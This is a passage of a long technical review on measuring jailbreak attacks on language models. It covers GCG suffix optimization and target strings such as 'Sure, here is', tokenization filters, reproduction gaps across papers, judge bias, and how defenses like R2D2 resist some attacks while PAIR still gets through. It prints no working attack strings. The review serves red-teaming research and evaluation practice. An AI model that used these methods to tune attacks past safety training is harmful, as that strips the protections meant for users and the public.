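Researchers usually take their targets from a benchmark. AdvBench supplies one target for each request, and so does *JailbreakBench* (2024), which took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Errors in these pairs of requests and targets can therefore affect many experiments.

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / llm-attacks/llm-attacks issues and pull requests* includes two bug reports for the official GCG code, titled "Goal-target Mismatch in AdvBench Harmful Behaviors" and "Error Dataset", that were still open when the list was compiled. It is unclear from the titles how many goal-target pairs are wrong or how badly.

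As a harmless example of such an error, suppose the request is "What is the capital of France?" and the target is "Sure, here is the capital of Spain". The search would look for a suffix that changes the subject from France to Spain. If it found one, the attack would count as a success under the verbatim-target rate, but a judge who compared the answer with the request would mark it as a failure. The mismatch would probably also raise the loss, because the model is more likely to repeat the country in the question.

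Errors of this kind are plausible given how AdvBench was made. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then showed an uncensored language model five examples at a time and had it write ten more. The effect on a published success rate is probably small, since each wrong pair can change the result on all 520 requests by at most 0.2 percentage points. But in a sample of 50, one wrong pair can change it by two points, which is as much as the space raised GCG++'s success rate on Llama 2 with cross-entropy.

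### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, usually between special markers. A researcher who uses a fixed target with these models has to decide where the target begins, and each option has a drawback.

- **Right after the assistant header.** The model normally opens its reasoning here, so "Sure" has to displace a marker that the model almost always writes. This is Llama 2's space problem again, and probably worse. A successful suffix would also make the model skip its reasoning, which changes how the model works as well as what it says.
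- **At the start of the reasoning.** This fits if the template already supplies the opening marker. But "Sure, here is" is an odd way to begin private reasoning, and the model has plenty of room to change its mind before it answers.
- **At the start of the final answer.** This is closest to the original idea, but the loss then depends on the reasoning that comes before the target. That text changes with the suffix. Generating it again for each of 512 candidates at every step would be very expensive, while reusing old reasoning would measure the loss in a context that the new suffix might never produce.

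An empty reasoning section would avoid the cost, but the result would then apply to the model with its reasoning switched off.

Huang and colleagues included one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After 100 steps, GCG succeeded on 50% of AdvBench requests as judged by GPTFuzzer, compared with 39% on Llama 3. Readers would need to know where the target began on each model before concluding that the reasoning model is less safe. A method such as NTA, which judges the text the model writes, doesn't need a fixed starting point, but it still matters whether the classifier reads the reasoning, the answer or both.

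### Defenses trained against one target

A fixed target also makes it easier to build a defense that works only against that target. If developers train a model never to begin a harmful answer with "Sure, here is", GCG's loss will be hard to lower and its measured success rate will be low. The model might still readily give a harmful answer that opens differently.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a version of the open model Zephyr-7B that the HarmBench team trained against GCG attacks. R2D2 is also relatively resistant to other attacks that aim for the benchmark's target strings, including AutoDAN. But it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request and depends much less on a target string. Beyer and colleagues describe this as a form of data leakage, because the defense was trained with knowledge of the targets that the tests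 would use.

R2D2's resistance to AutoDAN is evidence against the rival explanation that it learned to recognize gibberish, which GCG produces and PAIR does not. AutoDAN's prompts are readable but are optimized for the same kind of target as GCG's. However, AutoDAN and PAIR differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the target.

A better test would be to run GCG on R2D2 with a new target, keeping the suffix length and style the same. A large rise in success would show that much of the apparent robustness was specific to "Sure, here is". Running both targets on the original Zephyr would also help, because the new target might be easier on any model.

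The loss on harmless requests might not reveal this kind of leakage. In the test on 25 models, R2D2's loss for "Sure" was slightly lower than Zephyr's, so R2D2's training had not made it avoid the word in general. Whatever it learned about that opening seems to apply mainly to harmful requests.

Ordinary chat models may have a milder form of the same problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to avoid the standard openings or to correct themselves after using them. In that case, the researchers' own targets would have succeeded because this training did not carry over to other wording. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers offer it only as a possibility, and a mismatch in style would explain part of the improvement equally well.

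### Comparing models with different targets

Choosing the best target string for each model makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the model can be broken. A weak target can only hide vulnerabilities, and a real attacker has no reason to use one.

Tuning the target for each model is less clearly right for comparing models, because a higher success rate could mean that a model is less safe or only that the tuning worked better on it. With a fixed target, readers at least know what differed between two runs. Zhu and colleagues used a different uncensored model as the main match for each model they attacked. If the one for Llama 2 wrote poorer candidate targets, the attack on Llama 2 would look weaker for that reason alone. Their judge adds a similar risk, because errors that favor one model's style can affect both the choice of target and the final score.

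In their experiments, the choice of target changed how the models compared. With the standard target, the attack success rate was almost identical on Llama 2 (13.0%) and Llama 3 (12.8%). With one selected target, it rose to 24.0% on Llama 2 and 54.6% on Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look much less safe. Llama 3 also appeared easier to break than Llama 3.1 with one selected target but harder with four, though both differences could be chance because the test used only 50 requests.

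The standard target is not neutral either, because it suits Llama 2's style but not Llama 3's. A fairer comparison would tune the target for each model by the same procedure, with the same number of candidate openings, the same amount of computation to choose among them, and a final judge that played no part in the choice. Reporting results for both the standard and tuned targets would show how much of each model's apparent safety depended on using a target that opens with "Sure".

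## Code audits: suffixes that no typed text can produce

GCG edits a suffix as a list of token IDs, but a chat user types text, which the tokenizer converts to IDs. Several lists of IDs can spell the same text, and the tokenizer produces only one of them. If the search ends on one of the others, the suffix may work in the experiment but fail in a chat window. The program gives no error when this happens, so researchers have to look for the problem in the code.

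### A tokenizer with three tokens

Most current models split text by byte-pair encoding. As *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes it, the method builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens in the training text into a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them, until none applies.

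Suppose the vocabulary contains only "a", "b" and "ab", so the single merge rule joins an "a" to a "b" that follows it. The search puts [a][b] in the suffix. These tokens decode to the text "ab", which encodes to the single token [ab]. A round-trip check compares the two token lists and rejects the candidate because they differ.

Longer texts have more spellings. Four token sequences spell "abab", but typed text can produce only [ab][ab]. Each further "ab" doubles the number of spellings, and typed text can still produce only one of them. Real vocabularies work the same way. Geh and colleagues note that Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into [p][enguin], although [peng][uin] also spells the word.

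A GCG step easily creates such sequences because each swap puts a new token between two neighbors, and the new token may merge with either of them. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, followed Zou and colleagues in restricting the search to ASCII characters (unaccented English letters, digits and common symbols) because this makes invalid sequences less common. The restriction likely helps in part because some tokens hold only part of a character from another script. Such a token decodes on its own to a placeholder symbol, which encodes to different tokens.

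### Merges across the boundary

The usual check decodes and re-encodes the suffix by itself, so it misses merges between the request and the suffix. For example, if the request ends in "a" and the suffix begins with "b", the suffix passes because [b] decodes to "b" and encodes back to [b]. But in the full message, the tokenizer merges "ab" into one token, and the model receives that token instead of the two used in the search.

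The table shows four cases. The third column includes the last letter of the request, and [stop] is an imaginary control token that ends the user's turn.

| Request ends in | Suffix in the search | Text re-encoded as a whole | Check on the suffix alone | Check on the whole message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | [a][b] | [b][ab] | rejects | rejects |
| a | [b][b] | [ab][b] | accepts | rejects |
| b | [b][b] | [b][b][b] | accepts | accepts |
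| b | [b][stop] | [b][b][stop] | accepts | accepts |

The second and third rows contain the same suffix, which is reachable after one request but not the other. A suffix shared by 25 requests therefore needs 25 checks, plus another for each new request it is tried on.

This can happen with ordinary requests. In Gray Swan AI's usage example for *nanoGCG*, the placeholder for the suffix follows the last word of the request without a space, and the default starting suffix begins with the letter x. With the harmless request "Name the capital of France", the message would contain "Francex", which a tokenizer may well split differently from "France" followed by "x". The end of the suffix can merge with the template in the same way if the template continues with ordinary text. *nanoGCG* also allows attacks that insert tokens in the middle of a request, where they can merge with ordinary text on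 either side.

*AdversariaLLM* deals with this by tokenizing the entire conversation at once and comparing the full sequence with the one in the search. It then splits the sequence into request, suffix and template to identify the positions the attack may change.

### Control tokens that survive the check

The last row of the table shows a different fault. Every control token has a written form, which research software usually recognizes when it encodes text. The token's written form then encodes back to the same token, so it passes even a round-trip check on the whole message. A chat service that treats user input as plain text would split the same characters into several ordinary tokens. An audit therefore needs a list of banned tokens as well as the round-trip check.

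That list can be incomplete. Beyer and colleagues found that *nanoGCG*, the reference implementation of GCG they started from, did not exclude control tokens added to a tokenizer after its original vocabulary was fixed. They write that *nanoGCG* and HarmBench's code often let through special tokens and other impossible inputs. A suffix containing such a token could change where the model treats a turn as ending. Its success would then be partly due to the broken template, which can by itself make some models comply.

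Beyer and colleagues define admissible inputs as the token sequences that tokenizing a user's string can produce. This excludes control tokens and sequences that the tokenizer's merges make impossible. They advise storing the attack's state as a string that a user could send in a chat, and deriving the tokens from it. This takes more programming, but it rules out all the faults described so far, provided the software encodes the string as a chat service would.

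### How common the fault is

*AdversariaLLM*, published in November 2025, compared its whole-conversation filter with *nanoGCG*'s on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts. Its filter rejected 56.4% of the candidates and *nanoGCG*'s rejected 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and up to 15% of the candidates that existing filters had accepted could not be produced by any typed text.

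Out of 1,000 candidates, *nanoGCG* rejects 547 and accepts 453. If the stricter filter also rejects everything that *nanoGCG* does, the 1.7-point difference means that 17 of the 453 accepted candidates, or about 4%, are sequences that no user could type.

The paper doesn't define an affected run, but presumably it is one with at least one candidate that only the stricter filter catches. If so, the 94% adds little to the 1.7 points. The totals work out at 250 candidates per run, and if each independently had a 1.7% chance of being such a candidate, about 99% of runs would be affected. The slightly lower figure of 94% would mean that the faults are slightly more clustered than chance would make them.

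Some clustering is expected. Whether the front of the suffix merges with the request depends mainly on the suffix's first token, and each GCG candidate changes only one of twenty positions. Once the search accepts a suffix with this fault, about 95% of the next step's candidates have it too. That could explain why some cases reached 15% while the average stayed near 4%.

The paper doesn't explain how the 750,000 candidates were chosen or name the models behind the 3,000 runs. With *nanoGCG*'s default settings, one run samples 128,000 candidates, so 3,000 runs would sample 384 million. The audit's 250 candidates per run equals the default number of steps, which suggests one candidate per step. They can't be the candidates selected at each step, because those had already passed the filter, and more than half of the audited candidates failed it. The audit shows the fault is widespread in one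 large collection of runs, but the percentages may not apply to a particular model.

### Why an earlier count was much lower

In February 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues reported a rejection rate far lower than *nanoGCG*'s 54.7%. They wrote that the original GCG code samples 512 candidates and then removes the invalid ones, losing 5 to 10% of each batch. That is 26 to 51 candidates, whereas *nanoGCG*'s rate would remove 280.

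Chance can't explain a gap this large. A swap creates two new joins, one on each side of the new token. If the joins failed independently and nothing else caused a rejection, each would have to fail about 33% of the time to produce *nanoGCG*'s rate, but only 3 to 5% of the time to produce the older one. Several differences could be responsible:

- **The tokenizer.** Sitawarin and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2, Vicuna and OpenChat, all from 2023. *AdversariaLLM* supports newer models too, and a vocabulary with more long tokens gives neighboring tokens more ways to merge.
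- **The check.** A looser filter rejects less. One that compared only the number of tokens before and after the round trip, for instance, would accept a candidate whose tokens had changed but whose length had not.
- **The sample.** The older figure describes whole batches, while the audit seems to have looked at a small part of each.

Running both filters on the same stored batches from one model would show how much the check contributes. Until someone runs that comparison, neither figure should be quoted as GCG's general rejection rate.

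If the code does not replace rejected candidates, an attack reported as using "512 candidates per step" may have tested about 480 with the original code and about 230 with *nanoGCG* at the audited rate. Over 250 steps, *nanoGCG* would use about 58,000 forward passes instead of 128,000. Comparing attacks at an equal number of steps would favor one that tests a full batch at each step. The disadvantage is smaller at an equal number of forward passes, because rejected candidates never reach the model.

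Sitawarin and colleagues avoided the shrinkage by sampling extra candidates, filtering them, and cutting the batch to exactly 512. At *nanoGCG*'s audited rejection rate, a full batch would require about 1,130 samples. They tested the extra sampling only together with a change that stops the search from revisiting old suffixes. Together, the two changes raised the verbatim-target rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 76% to 88% after 1,000 steps, with the leading space already in the target. That is a difference of six requests out of 50, which could be chance (z is about 1.6).

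Filling the batches probably accounted for little of this. If 5 to 10% of a batch consists of replacements, the best candidate is a replacement in only 5 to 10% of steps, and without replacements the search would have used a slightly worse candidate in those steps. If more than half of each batch were rejected, the best candidate would be a replacement in more than half the steps, and filling the batch might matter much more. The researchers also varied the batch size of their black-box attacks and found no clear relationship with success. This result is only loosely relevant because those attacks had a fixed number of queries, so a smaller batch allowed more steps.

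### Whether the filter changes the success rate

A common fault can still have little effect on the result, and the direction of the effect depends on how the researcher scores the suffix. If the program feeds the stored token IDs directly to the model, an unreachable suffix can count as a success that no chat user could repeat, which makes the attack look too strong. If the program decodes the suffix and encodes the text again, the model receives tokens that the search never tested. The suffix may then fail, making the attack look weaker than one restricted to reachable sequences. A stricter filter prevents both errors but leaves the search fewer candidates.

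Beyer and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the experiment that changed one setting at a time. The many-trial ASR was 77% with their strict filter and 78% with *nanoGCG*'s, a difference of one request out of 100. Unlike *nanoGCG*'s filter, the strict filter catches boundary merges and excludes the control tokens added later, so even both corrections together made no visible difference on this model.

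The filter could still matter. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −11 to +13 points. Many-trial scoring also makes the test insensitive, because a request would drop out of the count only if every suffix that worked on it was unreachable. Single-trial scoring would show the fault more clearly, because it counts only the final suffix. If 4% of final suffixes were unreachable and all of them failed when typed, the single-trial ASR would fall by at most four points. However, the unreachable share could be higher or lower among final suffixes than among candidates, because the search selects for low loss rather than at random.

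A third run allowed non-ASCII tokens and reached 73%. The four-point drop from the reference could easily be chance (z is about 0.7). There is weak evidence from another task that a larger vocabulary can help the search. Geiping and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that make Llama-2-7B-Chat repeat its system prompt, and scored each suffix by how much of the prompt the model reproduced. Two suffixes made of ASCII tokens scored 69% and 73%, one without any letters scored 80%, one in non-Latin characters 82%, and one in Chinese characters 63%. Each score comes from a single suffix, so the order may not mean much, but the ASCII restriction evidently isn't needed for a suffix to work. Its main purpose is to keep the text intact. The researchers warn that Unicode problems may prevent readers from copying some of the printed suffixes correctly out of the PDF.

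### The 28% improvement

*AdversariaLLM* reports a much larger effect from careful tokenization. Its corrections raised the ASR of GCG by up to 28% over baseline implementations, using the same weights, requests and attack. This figure doesn't show how much a poor token filter lowers ASR.

It combines at least three changes: the filter, the handling of whitespace, and the tokens that mark the end of a turn. The paper does not report how much each contributed. It plots the comparison for only one model, Llama 2 7B, using HarmBench without the copyright requests and a many-trial score. Whitespace is known to matter a lot in that setting. In Beyer and colleagues' earlier test, which also used HarmBench requests and many-trial scoring, the leading space alone made a difference of 28 percentage points.

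The two results also come from the same group at the Technical University of Munich, and Tim Beyer is the contact for both papers. The later comparison may largely measure the earlier effect again. If so, the filter could contribute almost nothing, which would agree with the Llama 3.1 test. A stricter filter is unlikely to cause a large increase anyway, because it only removes candidates. It could raise success only if the baseline's suffixes were failing when re-encoded, or if discarding some candidates happened to lead the search to better suffixes.

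An experiment to isolate the filter's effect would correct the whitespace and end-of-turn tokens in both conditions and vary only the filter. It would also score every final suffix twice, once from its stored token IDs and once from its text. The difference between the scores is the number of successes that a chat user could not reproduce, and neither paper reports it.

In the double scoring, answers can differ for reasons unrelated to tokenization. *AdversariaLLM* found that generating answers for several prompts of different lengths in one batch often changes the output, even when the model always takes the most probable token. With the standard Hugging Face function, 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's batched answers matched the ones generated one at a time over 256 tokens. AdversariaLLM's own function raised this to 71%. Generating each answer separately would remove this source of disagreement.

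### The same text with different tokens

The fault matters only if a model's response depends on how the text is split into tokens. Geh and colleagues tested this with 15 multiple-choice questions, which they split in unusual ways without changing a letter. They sampled 128 splits at each distance from the normal one. Averaged over small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and a 7B version of OLMo 2, accuracy fell gradually as the splits became more unusual. With a mildly unusual split, the models still mostly understood the question.

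Refusals are more sensitive to how text is split into tokens. Safety training uses normally split text, so the researchers suspected that it would carry over poorly to other splits. They used StrongREJECT, a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully they comply. Llama 3's answers to normally split AdvBench requests averaged 0.02. With splits chosen to favor compliance, the average rose to 0.28, although the text was identical. It rose from 0.02 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 and from 0.02 to 0.21 for OLMo 2.

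They also combined the two kinds of attack, keeping the text of each GCG prompt but using the unusual split for the request:

| Model | GCG, request split normally | GCG, request split unusually |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

On OLMo 2, two laboratories could therefore publish the same request and suffix but report very different results if one scored stored token IDs and the other scored text. On Gemma 2, they would see no difference. An accidental merge at the boundary should usually matter less than these figures suggest, because it changes only a token or two, while Geh and colleagues selected splits for their effect. However, the gradual decline on readable questions may not apply to a GCG suffix, because the search tunes each of its tokens and the suffix has no ordinary meaning that could survive a change.

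### When token IDs are a fair input

A whole-conversation check would reject every unusual split in that study. The results still hold for an attacker who can give the model token IDs directly, such as anyone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model privately. Most hosted services accept only text, but a customer of one that accepts IDs could do the same.

Like suffixes that work only without the template, unreachable suffixes give someone who has the weights little extra ability to do harm. They are more useful to developers. A model that refuses a request when the text is split into tokens one way, but answers it when the same text is split another way, has learned a narrower rule than its developers intended. A search without a reachability filter can find such gaps. It can also test the strictest form of robustness, in which no input produces a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues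 point out that most research, including their own, has the more modest aim of finding attacks that people could use in practice.

A paper can leave the filter out if it states that the attacker controls token IDs. The result is misleading if the paper counts successes on sequences that text can't produce, but describes someone typing into a chat product or claims that its suffixes transfer to commercial models. Transfer tests through a text interface catch part of the problem because the service tokenizes the message itself, but they don't check the success rate on the original open model.

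### Practice in 2026

*nanoGCG* checks the suffix by default, so completely unfiltered searches should be less common than they once were. According to Beyer and colleagues and *AdversariaLLM*, the default check does not cover the boundaries.

*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) uses a GCG-style search to find suffixes that slow a model down. The suffixes interfere with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model verifies them together. The paper assumes an attacker who controls only a piece of content, such as a news article that a summarizing service will read, and can't change the surrounding prompt. A suffix that no typed text can produce is therefore useless to this attacker.

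They discard every candidate whose text does not encode back to the same tokens inside the prompts used for the search. They also require the suffix's first token to begin with a space, so that it can't merge with the text before it. (This space is unrelated to the one at the start of Llama 2's answers.) The space matters because they reuse one suffix on inputs that the search never saw, where the first check offers no guarantee. They ban quotation marks too, because these could break the format of the programming tasks in their tests.

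Even here, it is unclear whether Jones and colleagues discard invalid candidates before or after sampling. They describe the method as sampling 128 candidates and then discarding the invalid ones, but they describe the implementation as filtering first. At a rejection rate like the one in the *AdversariaLLM* audit, sampling first would leave about 56 candidates to test per step, while filtering first would leave all 128.

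This is a single paper, and its attack isn't a jailbreak, so it can't show how common such checks are among the many GCG variants of 2026. To tell whether a particular result is affected, a reader has to find out whether the check covered the suffix or the whole message, and whether the final score came from text or from token IDs. *AdversariaLLM* stores the complete token sequence for every step, including the system message and template, so results can be checked later. Anyone with the tokenizer can decode the sequences, encode them again, and count the successes whose token IDs are unchanged.

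## Reproduction attempts and failures traced to setup

When a second laboratory gets a different success rate for a published attack, a difference in setup is only one possible cause. The strongest evidence for it comes from changing the suspected detail, rerunning the attack, and checking whether the gap closes. The evidence is weaker if the original researchers disclose a difference but nobody tests its effect, and weaker still if someone only guesses at the cause.

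### Causes that a rerun confirmed

For GCG, the clearest case is the space missing from the Llama 2 targets in the official code. Sitawarin et al. and Beyer et al. both ran the attack with and without the space and measured more success with it.

A much larger reproduction effort, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of jailbreak. It used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. The agents had the original code for 22 of them and only the paper for the other 8. One agent turned the paper into a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line. The researchers then tested each attack in a setting from its paper, with the same requests and model and, where feasible, the same judge.

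On average, the reproduced success rate was only 0.26 percentage points above the published one, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than 10. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points according to the paper, or 5.9 when recomputed from the pairs of rates, because three of the printed differences don't match their pairs.

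The procedure also raised the average. When an attack fell more than 10 points short, a longer-running agent looked for the discrepancy and patched the code. The researchers then retested the attack and kept the patch if the result was no worse. They did not recheck attacks that overshot, even by 20 points.

This second pass covered the six attacks with the largest shortfalls. Five of them improved, and the mean gap for all six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. The final rates in the paper's main table imply a mean closer to −6 for the six attacks marked there. Without the second pass, the average over all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates instead of slightly above them.

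The gap shrank when the code changed, so faults in the rebuilt code probably caused much of it. Fang and colleagues write that small mismatches in prompt structure, control flow or retries can greatly reduce success, especially for attacks with a lot of supporting code. But they chose these six attacks for their low scores, some of which may have been bad luck. Rerunning the unpatched code would probably also have raised the scores a little, and would have shown how much of the improvement came from the patches.

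Another of their comparisons shows how much papers leave out. The agents rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. Average success was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The code added only 5 points for two of the attacks but 49 for GTA, a multi-turn attack. Fang and colleagues conclude that the code mainly settled low-level choices, such as default values and the required format of an answer.

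A reproduction that scores higher than the original isn't necessarily faithful either. The largest overshoot, from 68% to 88%, was for SATA-MLM, an attack that masks a key word and has the model fill it in. The researchers credit stronger retries and more consistent masking, so they tested a somewhat better attack than the published one.

GTA's success rate also depends on the AI model used for the planning step. When the researchers used a different model, the rate fell from 100% to 46%, while with no planner it was 94%. Someone who saw only the 46% result might have concluded that the original paper exaggerated.

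None of the 30 attacks is a GCG-style suffix attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* covers only attacks that don't use the model's gradients, and 28 of the 30 reproductions targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o. With a hosted model, the provider applies the chat template and tokenizes the text, so the researcher can't get either step wrong. Most of these attacks also don't optimize for a fixed target string, so of the four setup details, mainly the system prompt could affect the results. Most of the problems specific to suffix attacks therefore could not contribute to the average gap of about 6 points, and a similar project on GCG variants might find larger gaps. The finding about missing code should apply better to suffix attacks, because papers on them also leave out defaults that affect the result.

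### A cause the original researchers disclosed

Sitawarin and colleagues report in a footnote that another group told them privately it had tested its attack on Llama-2-7B with a custom system message that made the model more likely to respond affirmatively. The group had not released the exact prompts or the code because they were proprietary.

The footnote almost certainly refers to Lapid and colleagues, who published a genetic-algorithm jailbreak in 2023. In the same passage, Sitawarin and colleagues complain that this attack is hard to compare fairly with others because its developers have released no implementation, and that its effectiveness remains unclear. They don't make this complaint about the other attacks they discuss there.

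The disclosure shows that the setup was different and that the message made agreement more likely, but not by how much, since outsiders could not rerun the attack with the default prompt. In the system-message experiments on Llama 2, one friendly sentence made a difference of about 29 points on the 13B model and almost none on the 7B model. A message chosen to encourage agreement could have a larger effect.

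The result may be valid, because a developer building on Llama 2 can choose the system message. But it can't be compared with GCG's 56%, which Sitawarin and colleagues measured with Meta's long safety prompt. Comparing the two rates would credit the genetic algorithm with some of the system message's effect.

### Causes that are only suspected

One of the six worst gaps in *Jailbreak Foundry*, for an attack called ISA, did not shrink after the second pass. ISA rewords a request to disguise its intent. It succeeded on 72% of requests to GPT-4.1 in the original paper and on 56% in the reproduction. The second pass found that the rebuilt code already followed the original's core logic. Fang and colleagues think the remaining gap probably comes from details that pass did not cover: the formatting of the system prompt and messages, the default limit on answer length, and prompt serialization (how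 a program turns structured messages into the text it sends).

They also mention the quality of the rewording, the judge's instructions and differences between providers. They did not rerun the attack with any of these changed, and a list this long could explain almost any failure. The shortfall could also be due to chance. If both rates came from 50 requests, the difference would have a z of about 1.7. Among 30 attacks, we would expect one or two shortfalls of that size by chance alone.

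The gap is much wider for GCG itself. JailbreakBench (2024) ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the usual 500 steps and 512 candidates, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of 100 requests. Other groups had reported 54% to 56% with a separate suffix for each request. JailbreakBench attributes GCG's lower success rates mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

Harder requests can't explain most of this gap. Eighteen of the 100 requests came from AdvBench, which supplied the requests in the other tests. Even if all three successes were among those 18, the success rate would be only 17%. If the true rate were 56%, a result that low would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tries. The maintainers may have picked unusually hard requests from AdvBench, but they found that success rates were fairly similar across their sources.

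The change of judge is also unlikely to explain the drop from 54% to 3%, because the two judges were about equally accurate. GPT-4 judged the earlier result. When the maintainers compared several judges with human labels, GPT-4 agreed with the labels 90.3% of the time, and the judge they eventually chose agreed 90.7% of the time.

The setup may therefore still be the cause, including the template, the leading space and the system prompt. The long safety prompt is unlikely to be responsible by itself, because Sitawarin and colleagues got a 56% success rate with it, although they counted verbatim targets. The benchmark's suffixes and the model's answers are public, so other researchers could check whether the failed answers begin with the target or with a refusal, then score the same suffixes under other templates and prompts.

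The official GCG repository warns that running its scripts on models with other tokenizers will probably cause "silent errors", and it tells users to install a particular version of FastChat, the template library. The code has to record which token positions hold the suffix and which hold the target. If the recorded start of the target is one token late, the loss leaves out "Sure", which is often the hardest token to obtain. The loss can then fall almost to zero while the model continues to refuse. Because the program still runs normally, the failed attack makes the model look robust. The warning makes such a fault plausible in adapted code, but doesn't show that one affected any particular published result.

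### Arguments over a defense's score

Two known measurement problems affect circuit breakers, the extra safety training given to one of the Llama 3 models discussed earlier. One makes the defense look stronger than it is and the other makes it look weaker, so both its critics and its supporters have a reasonable complaint.

The test on 25 models showed that the standard target suits this model's style badly, so a failed GCG run may make the defense look stronger than it is. In the defense's favor, some of the reported jailbreaks may be false alarms. Hughes and colleagues, cited by Beyer and colleagues, found that automatic judges wrongly flag answers from circuit-breaker models more often than those from ordinary models.

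Repeated attempts make the second problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of answers from an ordinary model and 0.5% from the defended one. With 100 independent tries per request, the many-trial ASR would be about 10% for the ordinary model and 39% for the defended one, even if neither ever gave a harmful answer. A small difference in the judge's error rate between two models can therefore make a defense appear harmful.

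The choice of judge also affects the measured success of attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with the StrongREJECT judge on 5,269,564 answers and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. The models in the cross-model comparison were all derived from Mistral 7B, so even closely related models can need separate checks. If a reproduction uses both a new judge and a new template, researchers can't attribute a 20-point gap to the template until they score both sets of answers with the same judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defense check a small sample of answers, such as 100, by hand.

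### Other reasons a result may not reproduce

Hosted models can change after an attack is published. In early 2024, the benchmark maintainers mentioned above sent GPT-3.5 the GCG suffixes they had found on Vicuna, and 34% worked. After they released the suffixes, GCG's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, which they think was probably due to safety patches. A later test that found 5% would be correct for the updated service, but it would not be evidence against the original 34%.

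Differences in numerical precision may cause some reproduction failures on open models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports suffixes that increased harmful compliance in quantized versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models but not in the full-precision versions. Because the search took quantization into account, this shows that such suffixes exist, not that they are common. The answers also tended to be only superficially compliant, with little harmful information.

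*Jagged Robustness* did not test the reverse case, in which a suffix works only on the full-precision model. That case matters more for many reproductions, because a researcher with a small GPU may download a quantized copy of a model that the original team ran at full precision. Beyer and colleagues did a run with 8-bit weights, but they repeated the search on the quantized model, so their result doesn't show how well an existing suffix carries over.

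If a chat template inserts the current date, a suffix optimized on Monday and tested on Tuesday runs with a slightly different system prompt. This should matter little for readable attacks, but it could matter more for GCG, which tunes every token to the exact input. A researcher could measure the effect with little compute by scoring one set of finished suffixes under many dates. Fixing the date in the template would remove the problem.

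Batched generation is another possible cause. In the test by *AdversariaLLM*, it changed 81% of Llama 3.1's 256-token answers. The effect on success rates is probably much smaller, because a refusal is usually clear from the first few words. If the answers were equally likely to diverge at every token, with a chance of about 0.65% per token, only about 6% would differ within the first ten tokens. Fewer would change from a refusal to a harmful answer. Batching could therefore explain a gap of a few percentage points, but not one of 30.

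### Do large effects survive the noise?

A reasonable objection to this concern about setup is that research can progress with imperfect measurements. Beyer and colleagues present this objection as an alternative to their own position, citing evidence that architecture improvements developed on one dataset often hold up on others. Image generation also advanced rapidly even though critics had found serious flaws in its standard metrics. A small dataset can also reveal a large enough effect. Their example is Andriushchenko and colleagues, who reached very high success rates using only 50 requests.

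The objection is strongest for claims that an attack can break a model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the random-search attack succeeded on all 50 requests with the long safety prompt in place, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 100%. A later team might measure a much lower rate because of a faulty template, but the original jailbreaks would still be valid if someone had checked that the answers were harmful.

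Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. Average success was 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. This 70-point difference is more than ten times the average reproduction gap in the same study, so it would be hard to explain by the kinds of implementation error they encountered.

Most comparisons between suffix attacks involve much smaller differences. If two papers each test an attack on 50 requests and both success rates are near 50%, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points from chance alone. Removing the system message from Llama 3.1 changed success by 30 points. Together, these two causes could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 50 points. The gap between 56% and 3% for GCG on Llama 2 is larger still, although the attack and the model were the same.

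Comparing two attacks within one paper is safer because they usually share a setup, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. But some errors affect one attack more than the other. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran GCG++ on Vicuna, changing the loss improved success by 6 points with the correct target and by 62 points when the target had an unsuitable leading space. A researcher who always included that space would greatly overestimate the benefit of the new loss, even in a side-by-side comparison.

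The average effect of an attack can also be smaller than a plausible setup error. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreak techniques, none of which used the models' weights. Unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 points over 11 attacks, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models had an average increase of about 21 points. If the overall figure is a simple average of the models, the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero.

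Three of those larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have refused any prompt that looked like a jailbreak. They add that the judge or the decoding method may have distorted the result. The 7.57-point average combines weak and strong attacks, so an attacker who picked the best technique would do better. Still, an error one-third the size of the system-message effect on Llama 3.1 would be larger than this average.

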